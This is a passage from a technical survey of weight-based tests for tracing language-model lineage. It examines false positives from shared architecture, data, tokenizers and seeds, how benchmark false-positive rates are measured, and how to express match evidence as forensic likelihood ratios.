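An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning has a gain of about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune that is only a sibling of the candidates can reach about 0.25, so the tool requires a gain of at least 0.30 to classify a model as a merge. Monarch, which was merged with DARE, fell below this threshold with a gain of 0.219. DARE randomly discards part of each parent's changes, and the resulting noise limits how well any mixture can fit.

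Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the sibling's gain to chance, but it also follows from the geometry. Suppose a suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular changes of length 1. The suspect's squared distance is 2 from either candidate but only 1.5 from their midpoint, because averaging partly cancels the candidates' own changes. If the errors are squared distances, the gain is 0.25. With three such candidates it would be 0.33, enough to pass the threshold without any merging. Adding the base to the candidates solves this problem, since the base is at a squared distance of 1 from the suspect and no mixture is closer.

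Leaving out the true parent also distorts the proportions. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned descendant of Monarch. When the candidates included Monarch, the fit assigned it a proportion of 1.000 and nearly nothing to two decoys. When they included only earlier ancestors, the fit assigned 0.44 to one of Monarch's parents, although AlphaMonarch's developers had not merged that model in directly. The gain was too low for the tool to classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but the proportions alone would have suggested an incorrect merge recipe.

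## What shared architecture, tokenizer, data and initialization do to the tests

Two developers who have never seen each other's weights can pick the same published architecture, download the same tokenizer and train on the same public web text. Their models are still independent, so a test that links them because of these choices produces a false positive. Two models that share an initialization, however, are related by definition, even if neither developer copied a trained model.

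### Seven models built like Llama 2

Many developers have trained their own models using Llama's design, which makes architecture the easiest factor to study. *Training Leaves Traces* used its centered signature to compare Llama 2 7B with three descendants and seven independent models. It describes all seven as having the same 32 layers, main channel of 4,096 entries and 11,008 hidden units per block.

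| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Derived | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Derived | 0.995 |
| Code Llama 7B | Derived | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.0004 |
| InternLM 7B | Independent | 0.00002 |
| Yi 6B | Independent | 0.00002 |
| Baichuan2 7B | Independent | −0.000005 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | Independent | −0.00002 |
| Amber | Independent | −0.00003 |
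| Baichuan 7B | Independent | −0.00005 |

In the paper's text, all seven independent models score below 0.00005 in absolute value, but the table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA, eight times that limit. This discrepancy doesn't change the verdict, since even Code Llama scored about 800 times higher than OpenLLaMA.

The scores are about as small as expected by chance. Each block's signature has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so two unrelated signatures typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. Averaging over 32 blocks reduces this to about 0.00004. Six of the seven independent models scored roughly that or less, so their shared architecture had no detectable effect on this test.

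OpenLLaMA's score may come from a different calculation. The method normally searches for the best pairing of blocks. For unrelated models of this size, the search alone would raise the average to roughly 0.0004 and should make negative scores very rare, but the table has four. The table may therefore mix scores computed with and without the search.

Plain cosine gave 0.089 for Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, so the effect of a shared architecture depends on what a test measures. One common feature is the component along the identity matrix, which the centered signature removes. *Training Leaves Traces* found this component in six families of language models. It was strong enough to match every block's input matrix to its own output matrix, whereas at most 4% of matches succeeded in untrained models.

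The component does not depend on a particular initialization scheme. In small networks with seven initialization schemes, matching was at chance before training and reached 93% to 100% afterwards for six of them. In the seventh, the blocks had stopped contributing much to the network. A score based on this component would therefore indicate a resemblance between almost any two trained transformers.

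### Do models with one architecture share a subspace?

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a common subspace, largely regardless of initialization. Kaushik and colleagues stacked the weights of many models with the same architecture, subtracted the average, and looked for the directions in which the weights varied most. Unrelated weights should vary in many directions, but a few directions accounted for most of the variation in a collection of over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, 500 image models and 50 LLaMA models.

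If the weights of independent language models were confined to the same few dimensions, tests that compare directions could mistake unrelated models for related ones. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. If both were confined to the same 16 dimensions, the typical magnitude would be 0.25.

But much of the evidence comes from related models. All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral 7B, so they have a common reference point that independent models lack. The paper's mathematical analysis is also limited to models fine-tuned from shared weights, where it connects the functions the models compute to their weights. Kaushik and colleagues call this analysis "conditional motivation" because several of their collections had no shared starting weights.

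The symmetry behind the permutation test also limits what independent models can share. Training may concentrate a model's weights in a few directions of the main channel. If the channel's entries had started in a different order, which was equally likely, training would have produced the same directions with their entries reordered. Only the direction whose entries are all equal stays the same under every reordering. Independent models can therefore share an average level across the channel, but nothing in training should lead them to share a more detailed subspace.

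This argument applies only where positions are interchangeable. Image pixels are not, and Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first layers of image networks consistently learn similar filters. The rows of an embedding table aren't interchangeable if two models have the same tokenizer. The query and key entries in a model with rotary position embedding aren't interchangeable either, because each pair rotates at its own fixed speed. Shared patterns in these places would not be surprising. But in the MLP products of the seven Llama-like models, the scores were at the level expected for random directions in the full space, with no sign of a shared subspace.

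Singular-value tests ignore directions, so a shared subspace alone would not mislead them. However, GhostSpec gave some unrelated models high scores, and Kaushik and colleagues' quality check gives another reason for caution. They treat a layer as well trained if its exponent α, which describes how quickly its spectrum falls off, is between 2 and 6. If good training tends to push α into this range, a fingerprint made of α values is less able to distinguish good models. Reference models for a spectral test should therefore match the disputed models in training quality as well as architecture.

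### Training on the same data

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of shared data by training two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same public dataset, Dolma v1.7, each in a different order. The table compares the matching-agreement results given earlier with those of the three exact tests.

| Training tokens | Ranked distance | Matched weights | Matched behavior | Matching agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
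| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

Only one of the 16 values is below 0.05. If the models are independent and the tests are valid, each value has a 2.7% chance of being 0.027 or lower. The chance that at least one of 16 separate values is that low is

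$$1-(1-0.027)^{16}\approx 0.35.$$

A single value of 0.027 is therefore unremarkable. The 35% figure is approximate because each checkpoint is trained from the previous one and the tests use some of the same weights.

However, the other twelve values provide little reassurance about matching agreement, because they come from the exact tests, whose results shared data cannot distort. Only the last column addresses something uncertain.

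Shared data had a much clearer effect on the models' outputs. Zhu and colleagues measured the divergence between next-token probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where lower means more alike. It was −11.03 between the two independent OLMo models after 18 billion tokens, −10.87 between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna, and −10.62 between Llama 2 7B and Code Llama. The independent models' outputs were therefore more alike than those of Llama 2 7B and either model derived from it.

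Some weight-based scores also respond to data. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer models in the styles of LLaMA and Qwen. For each style, they trained a base model from seed 1000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, then continued its training on either children's stories or computer code. They also trained a model from seed 123 on OpenWebText in a different order, then continued its training on the same stories or code. The table compares these models with the seed-1000 base. The depth curves are the layer-by-layer standard deviations from the Pangu dispute.

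| Style and further data | Seed | Depth curves | Plain cosine | HuRef invariant terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, stories | 1000 (derived) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| LLaMA, stories | 123 (independent) | 0.950 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| LLaMA, code | 1000 (derived) | 0.489 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| LLaMA, code | 123 (independent) | 0.445 | 0.301 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, stories | 1000 (derived) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
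| Qwen, stories | 123 (independent) | 0.913 | 0.328 | 0.039 |
| Qwen, code | 1000 (derived) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| Qwen, code | 123 (independent) | 0.916 | 0.328 | 0.038 |

No threshold on the depth-curve score classifies all eight models correctly. Three of the four independent models scored above 0.9, while a true descendant that was further trained on code scored 0.489. The experiment shows that separately initialized models can score about as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B did (0.927) when they share an architecture and early training data. The eight models are much smaller than Pangu, though, and each of their curves has only 12 points.

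Tong and colleagues' broader conclusion that existing fingerprints mostly track the training data is too strong for the other two scores in the table. They applied a threshold of 0.8 to every method, which misses the LLaMA-style model further trained on code. A threshold of 0.4 on plain cosine, or 0.1 on the invariant terms, would have classified all eight models correctly. On these two scores, further training on very different data weakened the evidence of a real relationship, but shared data did not make independent models look related. The plain cosines of about 0.3 between models trained from different seeds probably come from normalization gains, which are near 1 in most models and can make up a large part of a small model's weight vector.

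### One tokenizer and two seeds

When two models share a tokenizer, corresponding rows of their embedding matrices represent the same token. If their training texts are also similar, the same tokens are common or rare in both. MDIR compares embeddings first, so it is the test most likely to give a false positive for common ancestry because of these similarities.

Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models with the same architecture and the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. For each of two seeds, 2 and 3, they trained one model on 12 billion tokens of general web text and another on 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical text. The four models form six pairs.

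| What the two models share besides architecture and tokenizer | Pairs | Significant match |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 | Yes |
| Dataset | 2 | No |
| Neither | 2 | No |

A common tokenizer was not enough for a match, with or without common data.

The experiment is more useful for identifying the cause of a match than for measuring an error rate. All four pairs with different seeds compare a seed-2 model with a seed-3 model, so they provide little more than one trial of independent starting weights. All the models also used the same tokenizer, so the results don't show whether sharing a tokenizer raises MDIR's trace by an amount too small to be significant.

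Zhang and Goldstein suggest that shared data may explain the similar patterns in these models' attention matrices, but rotary position embedding could also cause them. Its fixed rotation speeds make some query and key entries better suited to nearby words and others to distant ones, in the same way for every model with the same settings. MDIR's embedding comparison avoids this problem because no such rule applies to the main channel.

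A pair of larger models provides some further evidence about the effect of a shared tokenizer. Llama 2 7B and the first LLaMA 7B have the same tokenizer, the same developer and nearly the same design. Zhu and colleagues' exact tests on this pair gave p-values of 0.60 for matched weights and 0.25 for matched behavior, both typical of independent models.

### The traces of a seed

Tong and colleagues fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model in the style of LLaMA 2. About 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for the top prediction on 80% of the inputs. The favored tokens differed with the random seed used to initialize the model, but for a given seed they were stable across types of graphics processor.

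Training overwrites most of this pattern. The correlation between the preferences of a trained model and those of its untrained version was only about 0.006, but it levelled off above the random baseline. *Transformers Are Born Biased* presents the resulting test, also called SeedPrints, as one practical use of such biases. SeedPrints runs both models, so it is not purely weight-based, but it shows that traces of a shared initialization can survive training.

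The test gives both models the same random vectors in place of real tokens. It finds the outputs with the lowest average scores in each model and keeps those that appear on both lists. For each one, it computes a rank correlation between the two models' responses across all the inputs. It then checks whether these correlations tend to be higher than those between columns of random numbers, with a significance threshold of 0.01.

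After about 10 billion tokens of training, each of the eight models in the main experiment (four seeds in each of the two styles) still matched its own starting weights. None matched the starting weights of another seed, and the lowest p-value among those comparisons was 0.026. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that identical data and data order do not make fingerprints converge. But each comparison was between a trained model and an untrained one, so the two had no shared training data that could have made them alike.

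The independent models in the stories-and-code experiment are a better check, because they and the base model had all trained on OpenWebText. Their p-values ranged from 0.065 to 1, so SeedPrints linked none of them to the base. These p-values still lack the exact test's guarantee, because the null distribution comes from random numbers instead of independent language models. If two independent models responded similarly to the same random inputs, their p-value would be too small.

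The signal also weakens with long training. When tested against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna had a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶, while Code Llama, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens, had one of 0.002. Zhu and colleagues' exact tests gave p-values at the limit of computer arithmetic for both models, so evidence of ancestry lasts much better in the order of the hidden units than in token preferences.

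### Real matches without a copied model

Software often comes with a default seed, and two teams that set up the same architecture with the same code and seed could start from identical weights. A match between their models would be correct about the shared starting weights, but the teams may have done all their training separately. Tong and colleagues point out that seeds have no clear copyright status.

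A stricter threshold doesn't help in this situation, because the evidence for a common origin is real and can be extremely strong. An investigator who can regenerate the starting weights θ⁰ has a better option, which is to subtract them from both models and compare only what training changed:

$$\cos(\theta_1-\theta^0,\;\theta_2-\theta^0).$$

Suppose θ⁰ has length 1 and two separate training runs each add a change of length 1, perpendicular to θ⁰ and to each other. The finished models have a cosine of 0.5, but their changes from θ⁰ have a cosine of 0. Now suppose the second developer instead fine-tuned the first developer's finished model, adding a perpendicular change of length 0.5. The finished models have a cosine of 0.94, and their changes from θ⁰ have a cosine of 0.89. Real cases would be less clear-cut, since two runs that start from the same weights and learn from similar data may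 change in partly similar ways.

Public components can also produce real matches. Developers of models that accept images often take an openly licensed vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and attach it to their own language model. Two products with the same encoder share weights, but this is no evidence that either developer copied the other's language model. The same applies to openly licensed embedding tables, such as Mistral 7B's, which StripedHyena appears to have.

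A combined p-value can be very small even when two models share little. If one of 32 blocks matches with a p-value of 10⁻²⁶ and the other 31 are unrelated, Fisher's method would typically give about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for the whole model. An average similarity is a better measure of how much the models share. *Training Leaves Traces* copied between 0 and 16 blocks from one small 16-block network into another, and its score rose almost perfectly in step with the number of copied blocks. But the score didn't identify which blocks were copied, so an investigator has to test each component separately.

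Even separate tests need careful interpretation when the shared component is the embedding table, because new matrices that connect to the main channel can end up with that channel's inherited order, as may have happened with StripedHyena's down matrix. The hidden units inside a new MLP are still in random order, so agreement in that order is better evidence that someone copied the blocks themselves.

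### Why distilled students look independent

With distillation, by contrast, a developer can take a great deal from another model without inheriting any of its weights. The exact permutation test remains valid for a freshly initialized student, because the teacher's outputs carry no information about the order of its hidden units.

Tests that compare the content of units instead of their order have no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues' matching-agreement test, for instance, linked an original MLP to a new one trained from random weights to imitate it. The centered signature also compares content, but it did not link students to their teachers in *Training Leaves Traces*. Three students of small GPT-2 models scored 0.002 on average, compared with 0.003 for independent models.

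However, the students and teachers agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than models trained separately on the same stories. So the result doesn't show what would happen if a student imitated its teacher much more closely.

The word "distilled" in a model's name can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but its weights came from Qwen2.5-14B, and the benchmark in *SeedPrints* lists it as a derivative of the Qwen model. Depth curves, HuRef's invariant terms and SeedPrints all had an AUROC of 1.00 on the benchmark's distilled models, but they identified the models that supplied the students' weights, not their teachers. One model can also be both teacher and source of the weights, as GPT-2 was for DistilGPT2. Zhu and colleagues' matching-agreement test gave DistilGPT2 a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³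 against GPT-2 and 0.77 against the older OpenAI GPT.

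## How false-positive rates have been measured

Researchers measure a test's false-positive rate on pairs of models that they believe to be independent, called negative pairs. Three benchmarks of language models each have between 90 and roughly 1,660 negative pairs, and the best tests produced no false positives on them. But all these pairs come from a small number of separately trained models, so they provide much less evidence than one might expect from their number.

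### What counts as a negative pair

The largest of the three is LeaFBench, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SoK*. It has 149 model instances built on seven base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B, TinyLlama 1.1B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues compared each of 13 source models (base models or their instruction-tuned versions) with all 149 instances, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

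Many of the model instances in LeaFBench have identical weights, because the benchmark also evaluates methods that examine only a model's outputs. It therefore includes copies that differ only in their system prompt, sampling settings or access to document search. For a weight-based test, each such copy repeats an earlier comparison.

The published definition counts a pair as positive only if the second model derives from the first. A pair with Llama 2 7B Chat first and Llama 2 7B second would therefore be negative, and a test that ignores direction would get it wrong. But such tests scored perfectly with chat models as sources, so in practice the labels must group each base model with all its descendants. If the seven families are about equal in size, about 1,660 pairs, or six in seven, are negative.

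Zeng and colleagues built a smaller benchmark for AWM. Its 60 positive pairs cover six kinds of modification, including continued pretraining, pruning and upcycling, with ten pairs each. For the negative pairs, they took ten separately trained models of about 7 billion parameters and ten of about 13 billion, then compared every model with the others of its size, which gave 45 pairs per group and 90 in total.

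LineageBench, from Bin Adil and Aamir, has 13 positive pairs and 107 negative ones. They took each model's parentage from its developer's documentation because their scanner is meant to check the metadata on Hugging Face. The negative pairs match the 13 derived models with candidate parents from other families, and the candidate parents with one another. Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral 7B v0.3 for a model derived from v0.1, because those models do share ancestry.

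### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

Researchers often compare tests by their power, or detection rate, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and Goldstein report these rates for LeaFBench, and Zeng and colleagues report them for their own benchmark.

| Method | LeaFBench | AWM benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.634 | 0.300 |
| HuRef | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| Parameter distribution fingerprint | 0.992 | 0.750 |
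| MDIR | 1.000 | – |
| AWM | – | 1.000 |

REEF runs both models on the same text and compares their internal activations, so it is not purely weight-based. The parameter distribution fingerprint is the set of standard-deviation curves from the Pangu dispute.

All three methods that appear in both columns did worse on the AWM benchmark, which has harder positive pairs. The standard-deviation curves detected every model with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 30% of those with heavy continued pretraining and 40% of the pruned ones. LeaFBench has no separate category for heavy continued pretraining or pruning. Its derived models are mostly fine-tuned, quantized, merged or distilled.

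The 1% limit allows no false positives on the AWM benchmark, because 1% of its 90 pairs is less than one pair. On LeaFBench, it allows about 16. The rate of 0.992 there is therefore compatible with 16 wrongly linked pairs, which could all involve the same two base models.

An average can also hide where a test fails. In LeaFBench, HuRef and the standard-deviation curves both had a perfect AUROC for 12 of the 13 source models. For the other, TinyLlama, the AUROC was 0.937 for HuRef and 0.877 for the curves. Each test's overall result therefore depends on how many of the pairs involve TinyLlama.

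Accuracy is even less informative, because most of the pairs are independent. REEF's accuracy was 89.2%, but a test that called every pair independent would be right about 86% of the time if the families are equal in size.

### What zero errors proves

AWM made no errors on its 90 negative pairs, and Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner made none on its 107. Suppose a test's true false-positive rate is *q*. The chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent pairs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

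$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It gives an upper bound of about 3.3% for 90 pairs and 2.8% for 107. A test that wrongly flagged one in 40 independent developers would have about a 10% chance of making no errors on AWM's negative pairs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent pairs without an error. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned for 300 pairs in total, and say their perfect AUROC should be read as "no errors at this scale".

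These bounds are too optimistic because the pairs are not independent. Each of AWM's 20 base models appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model could cause nine errors. REEF, for example, scored 17 of the same 90 pairs above 0.8, on a scale where identical models score 1. Nine of those 17 are pairs of LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and OpenLLaMA models, which all have nearly the same design. Four of these models have 7 billion parameters, and all six pairs among them scored above 0.92. These six scores are high mostly for the same reason, which is that REEF gives high scores to models with this design.

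*Training Leaves Traces* reports that the 84 negative pairs in its largest benchmark come from only three root models. It treats the effective sample size as three because descendants of the same root are not independent samples.

A cautious way to allow for this is to use each base model in only one pair, so AWM's 20 models form ten pairs. If the base models are a random sample of those that developers train, the ten pairs are independent and the formula above applies to them. The table gives both bounds for a test that makes no errors, such as MDIR on LeaFBench.

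| Benchmark | Negative pairs | Bound if all were independent | Base models | Pairs with no model in common | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 90 | 3.3% | 20 | 10 | 26% |
| LineageBench | 107 | 2.8% | 8 | 4 | 53% |
| LeaFBench | about 1,660 | 0.2% | 7 | 3 | 63% |

The cautious bound discards most of the data, so the real uncertainty is somewhere between the two. But the cautious bound also reverses the order of the benchmarks. LeaFBench has by far the most pairs but the fewest base models, and the number of base models matters more for estimating how often a test links independent models.

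### Why seven reference models aren't enough

*Training Leaves Traces* applies the counting rule for reference sets and calls the result a conformal p-value. In this test, two models count as related if their score is higher than every reference score.

The rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that the disputed model, if it is independent, can be treated as drawn from the same pool as the *n* reference models. Every rank is then equally likely, as in the permutation test, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). For the comparison of Llama 2 7B with seven independent models, the minimum is 1/8, or 0.125.

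Code Llama scored about 800 times as high as the nearest independent model, but its p-value is still 0.125, the same as if it had barely come first. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 reference models, and this test used seven. Those seven come from only five development efforts, because two are versions of OpenLLaMA and two are versions of Baichuan. If each effort is counted once, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

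A gap of 800 times is stronger evidence than a narrow one, but turning it into a smaller p-value requires an assumption about how quickly higher scores become rarer among independent models. AWM's weakest positive pair, for example, scored 12 standard deviations above the average negative pair. If the scores of independent pairs followed a normal distribution, one this high would occur with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the tightest upper bound on the probability of a score at least *k* standard deviations above the mean is 1/(1 + *k*²), or about 0.7% for *k* = 12. Ninety pairs are too few to measure how often one-in-a-million scores occur, so they can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

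### Tuned thresholds and easy comparisons

If researchers choose a threshold after seeing the scores of the test pairs, the false-positive rate they measure on those pairs is too low. Suppose they set the threshold just above the highest of 90 independent scores. The measured rate is then zero, but the next independent pair has a 1/91 chance, about 1.1%, of scoring above the threshold.

The error can be much larger when pairs are dependent because they share models. In the AWM benchmark, the highest HuRef score between two independent 7B models is 0.120, for LLaMA 2 and MPT. If Zeng and colleagues had left out MPT, the highest score would have been 0.075. A threshold just above 0.075 would have given no false positives among the other nine models, but would have wrongly linked MPT to three of them.

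Bin Adil and Aamir calibrated their scanner's probabilities on artificial models, which kept the benchmark, LineageBench, separate from the fitting. But they write that they set the thresholds so that the released version produced no false positives on either the artificial models or LineageBench. Zero errors in 107 pairs was therefore a condition for release as well as a test result. The margin is still reassuring, since the highest negative pair had a probability of 0.66 and the scanner reports a match only from 0.90. Their paper says no pairs on this benchmark fell between 0.50 and 0.90, the range where the scanner withholds judgment, but the pair at 0.66 did.

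Holding back some models for a final test avoids the problem, as long as each family stays on one side of the split. If one fine-tune of Llama 2 helps to set the threshold and another appears in the final test, the test pairs aren't really new. *Training Leaves Traces* divided its eight small GPT-2 root models this way, using two for calibration, three for development and three for the results it reports. Zhang and Goldstein avoid tuning by deriving MDIR's threshold from its null model before looking at any pairs.

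A low error rate also means little if the negative pairs are easy to tell apart. The 107 pairs that Bin Adil and Aamir call hard negatives all combine models from different families. Such models often differ in width, depth and tokenizer, which already makes many kinds of accidental match unlikely. LeaFBench has the same weakness, since only two of its seven base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, have blocks of exactly the same shape.

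The disputed pairs in real cases tend to be more alike than that. Harder negative pairs would share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data, like the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained, or come from the same series, where standard-deviation curves often fail. Results on LeaFBench hint that such pairs are harder to tell apart. REEF's AUROC was at least 0.99 with Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B as the source, but only 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.77 for TinyLlama, a smaller model that copies Llama 2's design and tokenizer.

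### Scanning millions of models

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for one comparison can be too high for a search across many models. Suppose an investigator compares one disputed model with the 37 base models in Bin Adil and Aamir's database. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, the investigator would usually divide 0.05 by 37 and require a p-value below about 0.00135 for each comparison. Reaching that p-value under the counting rule would take at least 739 reference models.

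Scanning all of Hugging Face is far more demanding. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of repositories at 2.9 million, so comparing each with 37 base models makes

$$2{,}900{,}000\times 37\approx 107\ \text{million}$$

comparisons, nearly all of them between models with no relationship. The expected number of false alarms is the number of comparisons multiplied by the false-positive rate, whether or not the comparisons are independent. A rate of 1% would produce about a million false accusations. A rate of 3.3%, which AWM's perfect score cannot rule out even on the optimistic calculation, would produce 3.5 million. To keep the expected number below one, the rate has to be below about 10⁻⁸.

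No benchmark can establish a rate that low. By the rule of three, doing so would require over 300 million independent pairs without an error. Even if every pairing of base models counted as independent, researchers would need about 25,000 separately trained models, but the largest set in these benchmarks has 20.

False alarms in a scan would also come in clusters. If a test mistook OpenLLaMA for a relative of Llama 2, it would probably make the same mistake with most of OpenLLaMA's fine-tunes. A scan could then produce thousands of false alarms for one base model and none for most others.

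A false-positive rate near 10⁻⁸ has to be derived from a justified null model, such as the permutation tests' assumption that hidden units are interchangeable or, less securely, MDIR's assumption of random rotations. Benchmarks are still useful for checking a null model. Zhu and colleagues examined how evenly the p-values of independent pairs were spread, which uses every pair rather than only the few near a threshold. But even this check covers only ordinary p-values, so it can't confirm one as small as 10⁻⁸.

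Even a perfect null model accounts only for the test's own errors. If one uploader in a million accidentally publishes the wrong file, a scan will find a real match between the weights but attribute it to the wrong developer.

### Looking for relationships between whole families

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, looked for relationships between groups of models, so it didn't need a verdict on each pair. It examined Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built from Alibaba's Qwen models, using a catalog of 184 models and a similarity score that averages five measures of the weights. For each of the 37 Nemotron models, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in the catalog and calculated what share were Qwen models. Qwen models make up 12.0% of the catalog, so that is the share to expect if similarity had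 nothing to do with Qwen.

| Documented source of the weights | Nemotron models | Average Qwen share | Relative to the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 times |
| Nvidia's own base models | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 times |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0 |

The order matches the documented ancestry. Across all 37 models, the Qwen share was 1.27 times the catalog's (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.56), so the overall excess could be due to chance.

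VAIL's method, which compares how models behave, gave the same order on a separate catalog of 1,159 models. But Qwen models made up 20.4% of the models it found near the Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights, compared with 14.9% of the catalog. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without inheriting any weights. Chang and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but say their data can't separate it from differences between the catalogs and methods.

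The study doesn't measure a false-positive rate. A Qwen share of 20.9% means that about three of the 15 nearest models were Qwen models, compared with about two expected by chance. Many of the other twelve could be true relatives, since they could be Nemotron models that also descend from Qwen. A Qwen neighbor, meanwhile, could be a separately trained model of a different size that the Nemotron model doesn't derive from.

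Chang and colleagues tested the order of the three groups by shuffling the group labels 100,000 times. For the weight-based scores, the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest possible with that many shuffles. The test treats the 37 models as independent, although several are different sizes or versions from one series. Chang and colleagues caution that their uncertainty estimates may understate this dependence.

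Google's and Meta's models had no excess of Qwen neighbors in the weight-based catalog, but Chang and colleagues do not treat them as proven independent controls, because a missing disclosure doesn't rule out shared data or teacher models. They also say that similar weights can justify a closer investigation but are not enough by themselves to establish that one model derives from another. In their view, the evidence for a specific parent has to come from official documentation, verified checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis.

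## How much confidence a lineage claim needs

A test result can justify a closer look at a model but be far too weak to justify accusing its developer. How much evidence a claim needs depends on how plausible it was before the test and what happens if it is wrong.

### From a positive result to a probability

Turning a p-value into the probability that two models are related requires a prior, an estimate of how likely a relationship was before the test.

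Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 pairs of models, of which 1 in 100 is related, using a test with 99% power and a 1% false-positive rate. The test detects 99 of the 100 related pairs and wrongly links 99 of the 9,900 independent pairs, so a pair that tests positive has a 50% chance of being related. If the false-positive rate is one in a million, the expected number of wrong links falls to about 0.01, and that chance rises to 99.99%.

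Bayes' rule gives the same answers without counting pairs. With *R* for related, *I* for independent and + for a positive result,

$$\frac{P(R\mid +)}{P(I\mid +)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(+\mid R)}{P(+\mid I)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the result is for related models than for independent ones. In the first example it is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the final odds are even. The table repeats the calculation for other priors and false-positive rates, keeping power at 99%.

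| Prior probability of a relationship | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

A prior of 1 in 2 might suit a model that already looks suspicious for other reasons, while 1 in a million is closer to the right prior for two models picked at random from a large hub.

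A low p-value does not always mean a high likelihood ratio. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, matching the weights gave p-values of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less for all 69 related pairs. Suppose another pair of ordinary public models gets a p-value of 0.03. Independent pairs fall between 0.01 and 0.05 about 4% of the time, while none of the related pairs came near that range. The result is "significant" at the usual 0.05 threshold, but if anything it favors independence. The same p-value would be harder to interpret if someone might have disguised the model or copied only a small part of it.

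### How forensic scientists report a match

Forensic scientists face the same problem with DNA, glass fragments and footwear marks. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), makes a numerical likelihood ratio the preferred way to express the strength of evidence. If the data are good enough, the expert rounds a ratio of 10 or more to two significant figures. With limited data, the expert gives only an order of magnitude and a verbal equivalent.

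| Likelihood ratio | How probable the observations are under one explanation compared with the other |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

The Regulator considers a likelihood ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation unless the expert has a relevant, high-quality dataset, and few lineage tests have such a dataset. AWM made no errors on its benchmark, but with only 90 negative pairs, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3.3% even on the optimistic calculation. At that rate, a positive verdict has a likelihood ratio of at least about 30, which corresponds to "more probable". With the cautious bound of 26%, the minimum falls to about 4, or "slightly more probable". A score far above the threshold deserves more weight than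 these minimum ratios suggest.

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and changing either one can change the ratio completely. If a suspect model closely matches Llama 2 7B, the match may be overwhelming evidence against separate training, yet hardly help to decide whether the suspect derives directly from Llama 2 or from its fine-tune, Vicuna. The US Supreme Court noted a similar problem with DNA testimony in *McDaniel v. Brown*. According to the National Academies, the testimony underestimated the chance that one of the defendant's brothers would also match. It also confused the probability of a random match with the probability that the DNA came from the defendant.

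The Forensic Science Regulator also distinguishes between where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether they committed an offence. A lineage test provides evidence about where weights came from, but it doesn't show who copied them or whether a licence allowed it.

### Wrong files and faulty code

A p-value accounts for coincidence but not for mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that two independent models match by coincidence, and *e* the probability that a mistake makes them appear to match. If the test always detects related models, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

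$$\frac{1}{p+e(1-p)}.$$

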